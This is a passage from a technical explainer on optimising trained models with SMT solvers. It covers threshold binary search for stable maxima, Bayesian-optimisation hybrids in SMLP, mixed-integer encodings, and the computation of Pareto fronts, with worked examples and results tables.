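For a threshold T, the solver decides whether there is a stable setting whose output never falls below T. This is the formula from the previous section with "output ≥ T" added to the requirement β. A "yes" makes T a lower bound on the stable maximum, and a "no" makes it an upper bound. The next threshold is the midpoint between the two bounds, and the search stops when they are less than ε apart. With starting bounds of 0 and 10 and ε = 0.5, the example takes five steps:

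| Threshold T | Stable setting? | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 7.5 | no | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 6.25 | no | 5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 5.625 | no | 5 | 5.625 | 0.625 |
| 5.3125 | yes | 5.3125 | 5.625 | 0.3125 |

The search returns a setting with a guaranteed output of 5.3125. This setting is an *ε-solution*, meaning its guaranteed output z satisfies z ≤ y* < z + ε. The number ε, called the *accuracy*, limits how much guaranteed output the engineer can lose by accepting this setting instead of looking for a better one.

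The returned setting may be better than its guarantee. Any p from 3.8125 to 4.1875 passes the last threshold. If the solver returns p = 3.9, the lowest output in its region is 5.4.

Higher accuracy needs few extra steps, because each step halves the gap. Five steps reduce a range of 10 to less than 0.5, and eleven reduce it to less than 0.005. However, a step can take much longer when its threshold is close to y*, because many settings then fail only narrowly and the solver has to refute them one by one.

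If the engineer has no starting bounds, the procedure finds them by doubling. In the example, it would start from a guess of 0 to 1 and test thresholds of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The first three get a "yes" and the last a "no", so the stable maximum lies between 4 and 8.

The pseudocode in the 2022 paper also starts each threshold with no exclusions in the solver's formula, although it could keep all those made at lower thresholds. They remain valid at a higher threshold because a setting with an output below 5 also has an output below 7.5.

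### How the margin affects the accuracy

The margin δ affects the upper bound, although the definition of an ε-solution doesn't mention it. As the previous section explained, a "no" from GearSATδ rules out only settings that would remain stable if the radius grew from r to r + δ. An upper bound based on a "no" therefore applies to the stable maximum for radius r + δ.

In the example, with δ = 0.1, the stable maximum for a radius of 0.6 is 5.4. All five answers in the table are still guaranteed to be correct. The two thresholds with a "yes" are below 5.4, so the procedure is certain to find p = 4. The other three are above 5.5, so no stable setting exists for them.

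Now suppose the engineer sets ε = 0.16. The next threshold is 5.46875. The setting p = 4 passes it, but the procedure may exclude p = 4 because of a nearby counterexample and return "no". The gap is then 0.15625, so the search stops. It returns a guaranteed value of 5.3125, which should be within 0.16 of the optimum but can be 0.1875 below it. In general, the shortfall is less than ε plus the difference between the stable maxima for the two radii, which is 0.1 here. An engineer who needs high accuracy therefore has to reduce δ as well as ε.

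### Bayesian optimisation

In the two-day runs on Intel's models, the solver spent nearly all its time finding candidates and counterexamples. A faster method can do most of this searching, because a solver is needed only to prove that no candidate or no counterexample exists. A single evaluation of the model confirms a counterexample if the output is below T.

Brauße and colleagues chose Bayesian optimisation. It starts with a few evaluated points and fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every other point. An *acquisition function* then scores how useful it would be to evaluate each point next. A popular choice is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a point would improve on the best value so far, counting no improvement as zero.

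Suppose the best value so far is 5. A point with a predicted value of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of about 0.11. For a point with a predicted value of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the expected improvement is about 0.57. The optimiser evaluates the second point next. Its value will probably be below 5, but its expected improvement is higher because it could be far above 5. After each evaluation, the optimiser updates the Gaussian process and chooses again.

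Engineers usually reserve Bayesian optimisation for functions that take a lot of time or money to evaluate, such as the outcome of a physical experiment. A small neural network takes almost no computation to evaluate. Bayesian optimisation is useful here because it moves quickly towards very high or very low outputs, whereas the solver returns any point on the right side of the threshold.

### GearOPT-BO

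The combined procedure, GearOPTδ-BO, keeps the binary search and changes how each threshold T gets its answer:

1. **Candidate.** A Bayesian optimiser looks for a setting with an output of at least T outside the excluded regions. If it finds none within a fixed number of attempts, the solver searches. If the solver proves that there is none, the answer is "no".
2. **Counterexample.** A second Bayesian optimiser looks for the lowest output in the candidate's stability region. If it finds none below T, the solver searches. If the solver proves that there is none, the candidate is stable and the answer is "yes".
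3. **Exclusion.** Otherwise, the procedure excludes the settings around the counterexample, as in GearSATδ, and goes back to the first step.

The solver proves every "yes" and "no" answer, so a poor Bayesian optimiser can slow the search down but can't make the result wrong.

Most Bayesian optimisers can't handle excluded regions, so Brauße and colleagues give theirs a false value for candidates in those regions. In the example, suppose the threshold is 5 and the search refutes the first candidate, p = 1, with the counterexample p = 0.5, where the output is 2.5. If the optimiser later suggests p = 0.95, it receives the value 2.5 instead of the real output of 9. After a few such suggestions, its Gaussian process no longer predicts high values around the spike, and the optimiser suggests points elsewhere. The procedure also reuses the points it has evaluated to start the optimiser at the next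 threshold.

### The experiment on six Intel models

The solver-only runs were part of a larger experiment in which Brauße and colleagues tested all four combinations of solver and Bayesian search on the same six Intel networks, with the same ε of 0.05 and two-day limit. Z3 was the solver, and the stability radii were proportional to the knob values. In this table, a time means the search finished, and "≥" marks the best lower bound from a run that did not finish.

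| Model | Solver alone | Bayesian search for counterexamples only | Bayesian search for candidates only | Bayesian search for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.95 | ≥ 0.95 |
| 1 | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.50 | ≥ 1.00 | 1.00 in 8,353 s |
| 2 | ≥ 0.95 | ≥ 0.50 | ≥ 1.00 | ≥ 1.00 |
| 3 | ≥ 0.50 | ≥ 0.95 | 1.00 in 399 s | 1.00 in 514 s |
| 4 | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.95 | ≥ 0.95 |
| 5 | ≥ 0.50 | ≥ 0.50 | 1.00 in 1,195 s | 1.00 in 1,107 s |

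On every model, the full hybrid reached a higher bound than the solver alone. It reached the best bound of 1 on four models and finished on only three of those. On models 0 and 4 it was still at 0.95 after two days, so Brauße and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the combination found the best bound of 1 throughout their experiments.

The bounds of 0.50 are even weaker than they look, because 0.50 was probably the search's starting value. In all five runs with this bound, the search never accepted a setting, while every run with a higher bound accepted at least one.

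Finding counterexamples faster helped little on its own. On model 0, it reduced the average time to refute a candidate from 40 seconds to 0.16 seconds, but the bound stayed at 0.80 because the solver kept producing settings that were easy to refute. Better candidates helped more. On models 3 and 5, the two versions with Bayesian candidates finished after 20 to 33 candidates, whereas the solver alone had rejected well over a thousand on each model.

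Bayesian search was also reliable at finding counterexamples. In all 23 cases where it ran properly and found none, the solver proved that none existed. It failed to run properly 1,542 times because of errors in the software library, and each time the solver found a counterexample. Bayesian search alone may therefore give an engineer in a hurry a good idea of a setting's stability, though 23 cases on six similar models are a small sample.

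The search for candidates was less reliable. On the three models that the full hybrid didn't finish, the Bayesian optimiser stopped without finding a candidate 21 times, after about 100 minutes on average. Each time, the solver then found one in less than two minutes on average. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of points, so the optimiser gets slower as the search goes on. On model 0, it spent 25 hours looking for candidates, while Z3 ran for four minutes. Brauße and colleagues suggest restarting the optimiser from time to time. Judging by these figures, handing over to the solver much earlier would probably help too.

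Each time in the table comes from a single run, and solver times can vary a lot for trivial reasons. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) reports that changing the order of the constraints changed an SMT solver's running time by more than 25%. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Optimization* (2017) tested optimisation with Z3, Boolector and MathSAT on 30 standard functions and found that the choice of solver can also heavily influence performance. The difference between 399 and 514 seconds on model 3 is therefore weak evidence about which version is better, but a drop from more than two days to a few minutes is far too large to be explained by such variation.

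### Optimisation inside the solver

Brauße and colleagues compared four versions of their own method, but engineers can optimise a trained model in other ways. They can use an SMT solver with built-in optimisation, a search that only evaluates the model, or *mixed-integer programming*, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The methods differ in the problems they can handle and in what the engineer knows about the result.

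| Method | Covers all inputs and deviations? | Result of a finished run | Result of an interrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search with GearSATδ or GearOPTδ-BO | Yes | Stable maximum within ε, apart from the effect of δ | A proved lower bound, and an upper bound if some threshold got a "no" |
| Built-in SMT optimisation | No | Exact plain maximum for linear formulas | Best value found |
| Mixed-integer programming | No | Plain maximum, up to rounding and a small tolerance | Best value found and an upper bound |
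| Bayesian, gradient or evolutionary search | Only by sampling | Best value found | Best value found |

*Exploiting Partial Assignments in Optimization Modulo Theories* (Masina and Sebastiani, 2025) describes how built-in optimisation works. The solver finds a combination of true and false comparisons that the arithmetic allows, and a separate procedure computes the best value for that combination. The solver then looks for a solution that beats this value, and repeats the process until none exists.

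The two-neuron network from Section 2, y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1, illustrates the steps. Suppose the solver starts with the case in which both neurons are active, where y = 2p − 3x + 1.5 and x is at least 0.5. In this case, y reaches its maximum of 4 at p = 2 and x = 0.5. The solver then adds the constraint y > 4, which leaves only the case with h₂ = 0 and y = 2p − 2x + 1, where the maximum is 5. It adds y > 5 and finds that no solution exists, which proves that 5 is the exact maximum. Binary search would only have narrowed the maximum to a small interval.

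Masina and Sebastiani improve the method by leaving a comparison undecided when the formula is true either way. Fixing every comparison may confine the optimiser to an unnecessarily small region, so it finds a lower value and needs more rounds. They added the improvement to the solver OptiMathSAT, and their tests on linear problems support it.

According to *Scalable Optimal Deployment in the Cloud of Component-based Applications* (2020), OptiMathSAT searches for the optimum within a single run of the solver, whereas νZ, the optimiser for Z3, calls the solver repeatedly. Engineers use such tools to configure software. For example, *Domain-Knowledge Driven Configuration Tuning of Kubernetes Workloads* (2026) uses Z3 to configure Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on clusters of computers.

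Built-in optimisation treats every variable as a knob and ignores deviations, so in the spike-and-plateau model it would choose the spike. It can't solve a max-min problem in one call, because the solver would have to choose p to raise the output and p′ to lower it. But it can help with part of the problem. For example, once SMLP has returned p = 3.9 with a guaranteed minimum of 5.3125, the solver could minimise the output over the stability region to find the exact worst case, 5.4.

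### Mixed-integer programming

In operations research, embedding a trained model in an optimisation problem goes by the name of *constraint learning*. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, explain the standard encoding of a ReLU neuron. The weighted sum g that arrives at the neuron becomes the difference of two non-negative numbers, g = h − k, and a switch z, which must be 0 or 1, allows only one of them to be positive:

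h ≤ H·z and k ≤ K·(1 − z)

The constants H and K are upper bounds on h and k. If z = 1, then k = 0 and the neuron's output h equals g. If z = 0, then h = 0. For the neuron max(0, p − x) in the two-neuron network, p − x lies between −1 and 2, so H = 2 and K = 1 are enough.

The optimiser first lets each switch z take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program, which is easy to solve and whose maximum is never below the true one. The optimiser then fixes the switches one at a time and discards every branch whose upper bound is below the best valid solution found so far. Large constants weaken these bounds. With H = 1,000, the relaxed program allows an output of h = 1 at z = 0.001, although the real neuron needs z = 1 for any positive output. The relaxed solution then gives little guidance on which switch to fix next.

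Several tools generate these constraints automatically, including OMLT, Gurobi Machine Learning, PySCIPOpt-ML and MathOptAI.jl. AI4Europe's *EMLlib* does so for decision trees as well as neural networks, and its description lists completeness as the method's advantage and limited scalability as its drawback. Like built-in SMT optimisation, a mixed-integer program chooses all its variables to improve the same objective. An engineer who needs one setting that works at every temperature would have to put the program inside a loop that proposes candidates and searches for counterexamples, as SMLP does with its solver.

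Fang and Serra used an invented marketing problem to study what makes a network easy to optimise. In this problem, a company divides its budget among eight advertising channels and picks one of five social media platforms. They knew the true revenue function, so they could compare the network's prediction for the chosen plan with the plan's true revenue. They trained 1,900 networks with two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 neurons each and gave the optimiser up to 1,000 seconds per network.

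Among the networks with the best accuracy for their size, larger ones led to better plans, but the gains shrank as the networks grew, while solving time kept rising. The largest networks predicted best after the researchers deleted most of their weights, up to 80%, and briefly retrained them. Having fewer weights also makes the linear programs faster to solve.

The predicted revenue of the chosen plan was typically higher than its true revenue. Fang and Serra call this difference *optimisation bias*, a term they take from *Empirical decision model learning* (Lombardi, Milano and Bartolini, 2017), which had studied the same approach on the problem of distributing computing jobs without overheating the processors. The bias arises because an optimiser looks for the highest prediction, and predictions are often highest where the model overestimates. Even a perfect optimiser has this bias, so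 if the model overestimates the output by 0.2 at the chosen setting, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.005 gains very little. A stability requirement should remove some of the bias because it rejects narrow spikes, which may well be model errors, but it can't remove an overestimate that extends across the whole stability region.

### Comparing exact methods

Binary search treats the solver as a black box, so it may repeat work at every threshold. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, measured how much this slows the search. They built two optimisers from Marabou, a specialised verifier for neural networks. One calls the verifier repeatedly in a binary search, and the other keeps track of the best value inside a single search. They compared both with MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, and allowed two hours per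 problem. Each problem was to find either the largest output or the smallest change to an input that causes an error.

| Problems | Total | Solved by binary search | Solved by single search | Solved by MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, largest output | 180 | 82 | 97 | 90 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, smallest change | 225 | 123 | 174 | 138 |
| Aircraft position on a taxiway, largest output | 180 | 120 | 126 | 180 |
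| Handwritten digits, smallest change | 200 | 29 | 14 | 61 |

Binary search was never the best of the three methods, although it solved three problems that neither of the others could. The test was demanding for binary search, which had to continue until the gap was below 0.0001. Reducing a range of 1 to that size takes 14 steps, compared with five for the ε of 0.05 that Brauße and colleagues used. The other two methods had different strengths, and together they solved more than 99% of the 522 problems that at least one method solved. An engineer with a pure optimisation problem should therefore try both before binary search. None of these problems required stable settings, so the results don't show how the methods would compare on max-min problems.

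Strong and colleagues did not test the optimisation built into SMT solvers. They mention earlier reports that it scales poorly compared with floating-point optimisers because it calculates with exact numbers.

### Searches that give no proof

Strong and colleagues also ran three gradient methods on the largest-output problems, with median times between 0.13 and 0.35 seconds. The best of them, L-BFGS, often came close to the true maximum, but on some problems the gap was substantial. An engineer can't tell how large the gap is without the exact answer.

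For large networks, such methods may be the only practical option. In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) optimised networks with two to eight hidden layers of up to 10,000 neurons each. Their method follows the gradient uphill and, when progress stalls, restarts from a random point near the best one so far. A variant adjusts its step length to the size of the network's linear pieces. They compared both methods with an earlier local search, which solves a linear program in one linear piece after another and had already scaled better than the commercial optimiser Gurobi. After two hours, the earlier search was still best on the smallest networks, but the gradient methods were better on the large ones. Despite the paper's title, the networks were untrained and had random weights, so the ranking might differ for models of real systems.

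Searches of this kind give a true lower bound on the plain maximum, since the model does produce the output they report. They don't guarantee a lower bound on the stable maximum, because sampling can overestimate a setting's worst case but never underestimate it. If an evolutionary algorithm evaluates p = 1 in the spike-and-plateau model by testing 0.9, 1 and 1.1, it records a worst case of 8, but the true worst case within a radius of 0.5 is 2.5. An algorithm that picks the setting with the highest estimate also tends to pick one it has tested poorly.

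Gradient search could still be useful inside SMLP. Brauße and colleagues point out that their procedure doesn't depend on a particular Bayesian optimiser, and its guarantees come from the solver alone. A gradient step on a small network takes a fraction of a second however many points the search has already tried, so gradient search would avoid the growing computation time that slowed the Bayesian search on models 0, 2 and 4.

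## How is a Pareto front computed when objectives conflict?

The search in the previous section raises a threshold on a single number, but engineers usually want several things from a design. For example, a transmitter should send a clean signal and use little power, but beyond some point improving one makes the other worse. Kumar's 33 earthquake models had a similar conflict between accuracy and compliance. When objectives conflict, usually no single setting is best, so the solver has to find the settings with the best trade-offs.

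Take a small decision tree with one knob p and two outputs, both of which the engineer wants to maximise:

| Knob | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ p < 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 ≤ p < 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 ≤ p < 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 ≤ p < 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 ≤ p ≤ 5 | 7 | 4 |

One result *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every objective and strictly better in at least one. Here (7, 4) dominates (6, 3), so nobody has a reason to choose (6, 3). The other four results, which no result dominates, form the *Pareto front*. The engineer chooses among them by deciding how much y₂ an extra unit of y₁ is worth.

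Many settings can produce the same point on the front. In *The Guided Improvement Algorithm for Exact, General-Purpose, Many-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, Rayside, Estler and Jackson (2009) studied a model of planning decisions for NASA's return to the moon, with weight and risk as the objectives. Its front had 36 points, produced by 1,683 plans. Solvers therefore usually return one setting per point.

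### Guided improvement

Dominance is easy to write as a formula. A result (y₁, y₂) dominates (a, b) if

y₁ ≥ a and y₂ ≥ b and (y₁ > a or y₂ > b).

The guided improvement algorithm by Rayside and colleagues uses this formula with an ordinary solver that can't optimise:

1. **Start.** Find any legal setting that the blocking constraints allow. If there is none, the front is complete.
2. **Climb.** Search for a setting whose result dominates the current one. If there is one, move to it and repeat this step.
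3. **Record.** If there is none, the current result (a, b) is on the front.
4. **Block.** Add the constraint "y₁ > a or y₂ > b", which excludes (a, b) and everything it dominates. Go back to the first step.

If the solver happens to start at (6, 3), a run on the tree could look like this:

| Call | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any result? | (6, 3) |
| 2 | Does anything dominate (6, 3)? | (7, 4) |
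| 3 | Does anything dominate (7, 4)? | unsat, so record (7, 4) |
| 4 | Any result with y₁ > 7 or y₂ > 4? | (5, 5) |
| 5 | Does anything dominate (5, 5)? | unsat, so record (5, 5) |
| 6 | Any result that is also outside the block of (5, 5)? | (4, 8) |
| 7 | Does anything dominate (4, 8)? | unsat, so record (4, 8) |
| 8 | Any result that is also outside the block of (4, 8)? | (2, 9) |
| 9 | Does anything dominate (2, 9)? | unsat, so record (2, 9) |
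| 10 | Any result outside all four blocks? | unsat, so stop |

A front with P points takes at least 2P + 1 solver calls: two per point, to find it and prove that nothing dominates it, and one at the end to prove that no points are left. The minimum for this tree is nine calls, and the detour through (6, 3) adds one. An engineer who stops the run early still has points that are certain to be on the front, but may be missing others.

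Rayside and colleagues compared guided improvement with an older method that, instead of climbing, blocks whatever each new result dominates, whether or not that result is on the front, and discards dominated results as it goes. On the tree, it would need only six calls after the same start, because it has just one unsat answer to prove. But if it stops early, none of its results is certain to be on the front. It can also collect many mediocre results. On one problem with 207 Pareto points, it made 1,811 calls and ran for 29.6 hours, while guided improvement made 549 calls and took 11.5 hours. The older method was faster at placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a problem where just finding a legal solution is hard.

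The number of climbing steps depends on which solutions the solver happens to return. If a model can produce (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (1000, 1000), the solver might return all thousand results in that order. Guo, Blais and colleagues proved that long climbs are unlikely if the solver's choices are random enough (*A Worst-Case Analysis of Constraint-Based Algorithms for Exact Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*). They assume that when k solutions are possible, the solver returns each with probability at least c/k, for some constant c of at most 1.

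The proof lists the solutions so that only earlier ones can improve on a given solution. With probability at least c/2, a call returns a solution from the first half of the list, and then at most half of the solutions remain. Each halving therefore takes at most 2/c calls on average. With n solutions in total, the solver needs at most (2 log₂ n)/c sat answers on average to reach a Pareto point.

For a problem with 25 yes-or-no decisions, n is at most 2²⁵, so the limit is 50/c. In runs by Rayside and colleagues, problems of this size needed only 1.4 to 3.5 sat answers per point. But real solvers don't choose at random, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient solver with such a guarantee is hard to build. Their result helps explain why climbs tend to be short, but it doesn't guarantee short climbs for solvers such as Z3.

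### Why weighted sums miss points

Many engineers combine the objectives into a single score instead, such as

w·y₁ + (1 − w)·y₂,

where the weight w is between 0 and 1. They then maximise the score for several values of w. As long as both weights are positive, the best result is always on the front, because any result that dominated it would have a higher score. The reverse is not true, since some points on the front are not the best for any weight.

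On the tree, (5, 5) is such a point. It scores 5 for every w. It would need w ≥ 3/4 to match (4, 8), which scores 8 − 4w, and w ≤ 1/3 to match (7, 4), which scores 4 + 3w, so no weight selects it. A weight below 1/3 selects (2, 9), one between 1/3 and 4/7 selects (4, 8), and a higher one selects (7, 4). The lowest winning score, compared with 5 for (5, 5), is about 5.71, at w = 4/7, where (4, 8) and (7, 4) tie.

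In a plot of the results, (5, 5) lies below the line from (4, 8) to (7, 4). Weighted sums miss every point in such a dent, however finely the engineer varies the weights, so they can miss the most balanced design. Legriel, Cotton and Maler, in *On Universal Search Strategies for Multi-Criteria Optimization Using Weighted Sums*, developed a local search that keeps switching between weights. A local search may come across a point like (5, 5) along the way, which an exact optimiser of the weighted sum will never return.

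A better use of a single-objective optimiser is to maximise one output and set a minimum for the other. On the tree, maximising y₁ subject to y₂ ≥ 5 gives (5, 5). This is the ε-constraint method, where ε is the minimum for the other objective, not an accuracy. With two objectives, the engineer can start without a minimum, record the best point, require a higher y₂ than that point has, and repeat. If several points tie for the best y₁, the optimiser must pick the one with the highest y₂, or it may return a dominated point.

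### Pareto modes in SMT solvers

Two solvers with built-in optimisation can do this work themselves. Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein (2015), in *νZ*, describe three ways in which Z3 handles several objectives. Sebastiani and Trentin, in *OPTIMATHSAT*, describe a further one for their own solver, which maximises the lowest of the objectives. On the tree, the four give quite different results:

| Mode | What the solver looks for | Result on the tree |
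|---|---|---|
| Box | The best value of each objective separately | y₁ = 7 and y₂ = 9, at different settings |
| Lexicographic | The best y₁, then the best y₂ among the ties | (7, 4) |
| Max-min | The highest value that both objectives reach | (5, 5) |
| Pareto | Every point on the front | (2, 9), (4, 8), (5, 5) and (7, 4) |

No single setting achieves both values in the box result, (7, 9), so it is a mistake to read that result as one design. Z3 uses the lexicographic mode by default, so someone who lists two objectives without changing the mode gets only one end of the front. The lexicographic mode is useful when the priorities are clear. Bjørner and colleagues used it for an experimental warehouse manager at Microsoft that assigns shipments to trucks.

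Z3's Pareto mode uses guided improvement. In an example by Bjørner and colleagues, x and y are non-negative integers that add up to 10, and the solver returns all 11 Pareto points. OptiMathSAT gained a Pareto mode in version 1.5.0, according to its *C API Reference*. Like built-in single-objective optimisation, these modes treat every variable as a knob and don't require settings to be stable.

### Continuous outputs

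A decision tree has finitely many results, but the outputs of a neural network or a polynomial usually vary continuously. If x and y in the Z3 example may be any real numbers, all pairs that add up to 10 are on the front. Each recorded point then blocks only itself, so the run never ends. The source file *opt_pareto.cpp* (Bjorner, 2014) requires only a strict improvement, with no minimum size, so nothing in the loop prevents this.

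A single climb could also go on forever in smaller and smaller steps. Sebastiani and Trentin describe the same problem with one objective, where a search that keeps halving the remaining range may never reach the optimum. OptiMathSAT avoids this by alternating the halving with steps that compute an exact optimum for one combination of comparisons.

One remedy is to accept an error of ε in each objective. A set of results is an *ε-approximation* of the front if, for every point on the front, some result in the set is at most ε worse in each objective. Two changes to guided improvement achieve this. A climbing step must improve at least one objective by ε or more without making another worse, and a recorded result (a, b) blocks everything with y₁ < a + ε and y₂ < b + ε. Each new result then differs from every recorded one by at least ε in some objective, so only finitely many fit in a bounded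 range. Once the blocks cover every possible result, any possible result is less than ε better than some recorded one in each objective.

For example, let y₁ = p and y₂ = 1 − p, with p from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. Every p is on the front. If the solver returns p = 0.5, the block covers all settings between 0.25 and 0.75. If it then returns 0.1 and 0.8, the three blocks together cover the whole range, and the run ends after seven calls.

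In 2010, Legriel, Le Guernic and colleagues, in *Approximating the Pareto Front of Multi-criteria Optimization Problems*, developed a method that extends binary search to several dimensions and also shows at every moment how good the approximation is. Each query checks whether some setting reaches a given threshold in every objective at once. If one does, the engineer can use the result; otherwise, the method rules out every result at least as good as the thresholds in all objectives.

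The solver's answers leave a zone between what it has found and what it has ruled out. The method keeps a list of the most optimistic corners of this zone, which Legriel and colleagues call *knee points*. For each corner, it computes the gap to the nearest result found so far, measured as the largest shortfall in any objective. It then takes the corner with the widest gap and queries the point half that gap below it in every objective. A "yes" halves the gap, and a "no" replaces the corner with less optimistic ones.

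Legriel and colleagues describe the method for costs to be minimised, but it works the same way for maximisation. On the example with y₁ = p and y₂ = 1 − p, the search starts with (0, 0) as a level that is certainly achievable and (1, 1) as the only corner:

| Query: y₁ and y₂ at least | Answer | Corners still possible | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | yes | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | no | (0.75, 1), (1, 0.75) | 0.5 |
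| 0.5 and 0.75 | no | (0.5, 1), (1, 0.75) | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.5 | no | (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | yes | the same three | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | yes | the same three | 0.25 |

After six queries, the engineer has three designs and a proof that no design beats all of them by more than 0.25. A regular grid with the same spacing would have taken 16 queries. If the run stops early, the last column still gives a valid bound.

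Legriel and colleagues used the method with the SMT solver Yices on a real scheduling problem, distributing up to 30 computing jobs over eight processors with three different speeds. The costs were running time and energy. They obtained fronts with an accuracy of 0.05 but did not report how long this took, because some queries close to the front practically never finished. They planned a version with a time limit for each query. A query that times out does not show that no solution exists, so the result would be close to the best front the solver can find within the limit, which may not be close to the true front.

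### How the cost grows

Adding objectives makes it less likely that one result dominates another. If the objectives are independent and results are random, the chance that one of two results dominates the other is 1/2 with two objectives, 1/4 with three and 1/8 with four. So the front tends to contain a larger share of the results.

Rayside and colleagues measured this effect on the knapsack problem, in which the solver chooses from 25 items with random profits and weights. Each objective is the total of a different kind of profit, and each also adds a weight limit. They compared guided improvement with an adaptive version of the ε-constraint method, which used the commercial optimiser CPLEX:

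| Objectives | Points on the front | Calls, guided improvement | Time, guided improvement | Calls, ε-constraint | Time, ε-constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 73 | 6.8 minutes | 35 | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 207 | 549 | 11.5 hours | 9,571 | 23 minutes |
| 4 | 813 | 1,938 | 45 hours | – | stopped with an error |

Guided improvement needed fewer solver calls per point as the front grew, from 4.6 with two objectives to 2.4 with four, close to the minimum of two. Total time still rose steeply, because there were 50 times as many points and the average call took 84 seconds instead of 6. These times were measured on a 2000s desktop computer, so their growth matters more than their absolute values.

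With two or three objectives, the optimiser was much faster than the solver, even when it made many more calls. However, the number of calls it makes can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. On a smaller problem with 15 items and four objectives, it made 19,507 calls and took 43 minutes, while guided improvement made 129 calls and took 42 seconds. Rayside and colleagues also found that the program they had received for the ε-constraint method sometimes reported dominated points. Its author has since corrected it. Comparing all returned points with one another takes little computation and can catch such errors.

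A problem with many objectives can still have a small front. In another case study, Rayside and colleagues scheduled satellite launches for NASA, with one objective for each of six scientific communities. The decisions could be combined in about 5 × 10¹⁷ ways, but the front had only 67 points, which guided improvement found in 5.9 minutes.

For continuous fronts, the cost also depends on the accuracy. Legriel and colleagues point out that a grid of (1/ε)^d queries is always enough for d objectives, and that some fronts can't be approximated with fewer than (1/ε)^(d−1) points. Slanted fronts like the one in the example need the most points, while a front that runs almost parallel to the axes needs only a few. On artificial fronts, their method stayed far below the upper limit:

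| Objectives | ε | Upper limit | Average queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 400 | 11 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 1,600 | 36 | 111 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 8,000 | 124 | 607 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 64,000 | 813 | 3,811 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 160,000 | 1,091 | 5,970 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 2,560,000 | 11,560 | 46,906 |

At ε = 0.05, each objective beyond the second multiplied the average number of queries by about ten. A binary search for one objective needs about five queries at this accuracy, so two objectives take roughly twice as many and four take hundreds of times as many. In these tests, a simple program that knew the front answered the queries instantly. A real solver would probably take longest on queries close to the front, which is where the method concentrates them.

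### SMLP's Pareto option

SMLP optimises several objectives together when the user sets the option "-pareto t". With "-pareto f", it optimises each one separately, as in the box mode. In both cases, the value of an objective is its worst case over the stability region and all legal inputs.

The stability requirement can change the front considerably. If the knob of the decision tree can be off by up to 0.6, the region around p = 2 runs from 1.4 to 2.6 and includes the results (4, 8) and (5, 5). The setting therefore guarantees only (4, 5), meaning y₁ ≥ 4 and y₂ ≥ 5. These two minima come from different deviations, and the tree never outputs (4, 5) itself.

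Checking every setting this way gives the front (2, 9), (4, 5) and (7, 4). The end points (2, 9) and (7, 4) stay on the front because SMLP ignores deviations beyond the declared range, so a setting such as p = 5 stays in its leaf. An engineer who computed the ordinary front first and then checked its settings for stability would reject every setting that gives (4, 8) or (5, 5) and miss the compromise of (4, 5).

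Objectives often have different units, so SMLP scales them before applying the accuracy ε. The example results in the manual by Brauße and colleagues match the min-max scaling from Section 2. One objective ranges from 0.24 to about 10.7 and the other from about 1.08 to 102.4, so with ε = 0.05 the accuracy would be about 0.52 for the first and 5.1 for the second. A single extreme value in the training data widens the range and makes the result less accurate in the original units, so it's worth checking for outliers before choosing ε.

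A run with "-pareto t" returns one point rather than a front. The manual describes a search for "a Pareto optimum", and its example results contain one knob setting, with a guaranteed threshold for each objective. Brauße and colleagues say they extended their single-objective algorithms to "Pareto point computations" but don't give the steps.

A threshold search can be extended in this way by first finding the highest threshold that all scaled objectives can reach together. The search then raises each objective in turn while keeping the others at or above the levels already reached. Without the second stage, the result might not be on the front. If the tree also had a leaf with (5, 6), the highest common threshold would still be 5, and the solver could return the dominated point (5, 5).

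With this approach, scaling affects which point the search returns. On the original tree, without a stability requirement, the search returns (5, 5) when the outputs are unscaled. Scaling turns (5, 5) into (0.6, 0.33) and (4, 8) into (0.4, 0.83), so the highest common threshold becomes 0.4 and the search returns (4, 8). Both points are on the front, but the choice between them depends on the ranges in the training data, not on the engineer's priorities.

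An engineer can find more of the front by using SMLP with the ε-constraint method, adding a minimum for y₂ to the requirement β and maximising y₁. Each run returns a stable trade-off. With a radius of 0.6 and the requirement y₂ ≥ 5, the result is (4, 5).

Each of these runs is a complete search for a stable optimum. If the additional requirement doesn't change the running time much, ten points on a front would take between an hour and a half and a day at the speed of the three full-hybrid runs that finished on Intel's models. Those experiments had signal quality as their only output, so they don't show how well SMLP's Pareto option works on real designs.

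## How large a neural network can be checked?

The searches in the last three sections call the solver again and again, so the time for one call limits the models they can handle. With a neural network, that time depends mostly on the ReLU neurons. A neuron is *undecided* if the weighted sum that arrives at it is negative for some cases in the domain and positive for others. As Section 2 showed, n undecided neurons allow up to 2ⁿ linear cases, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. (Researchers often call a decided neuron "stable", which has nothing to do with the stable settings of the previous sections.)

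### The worst case

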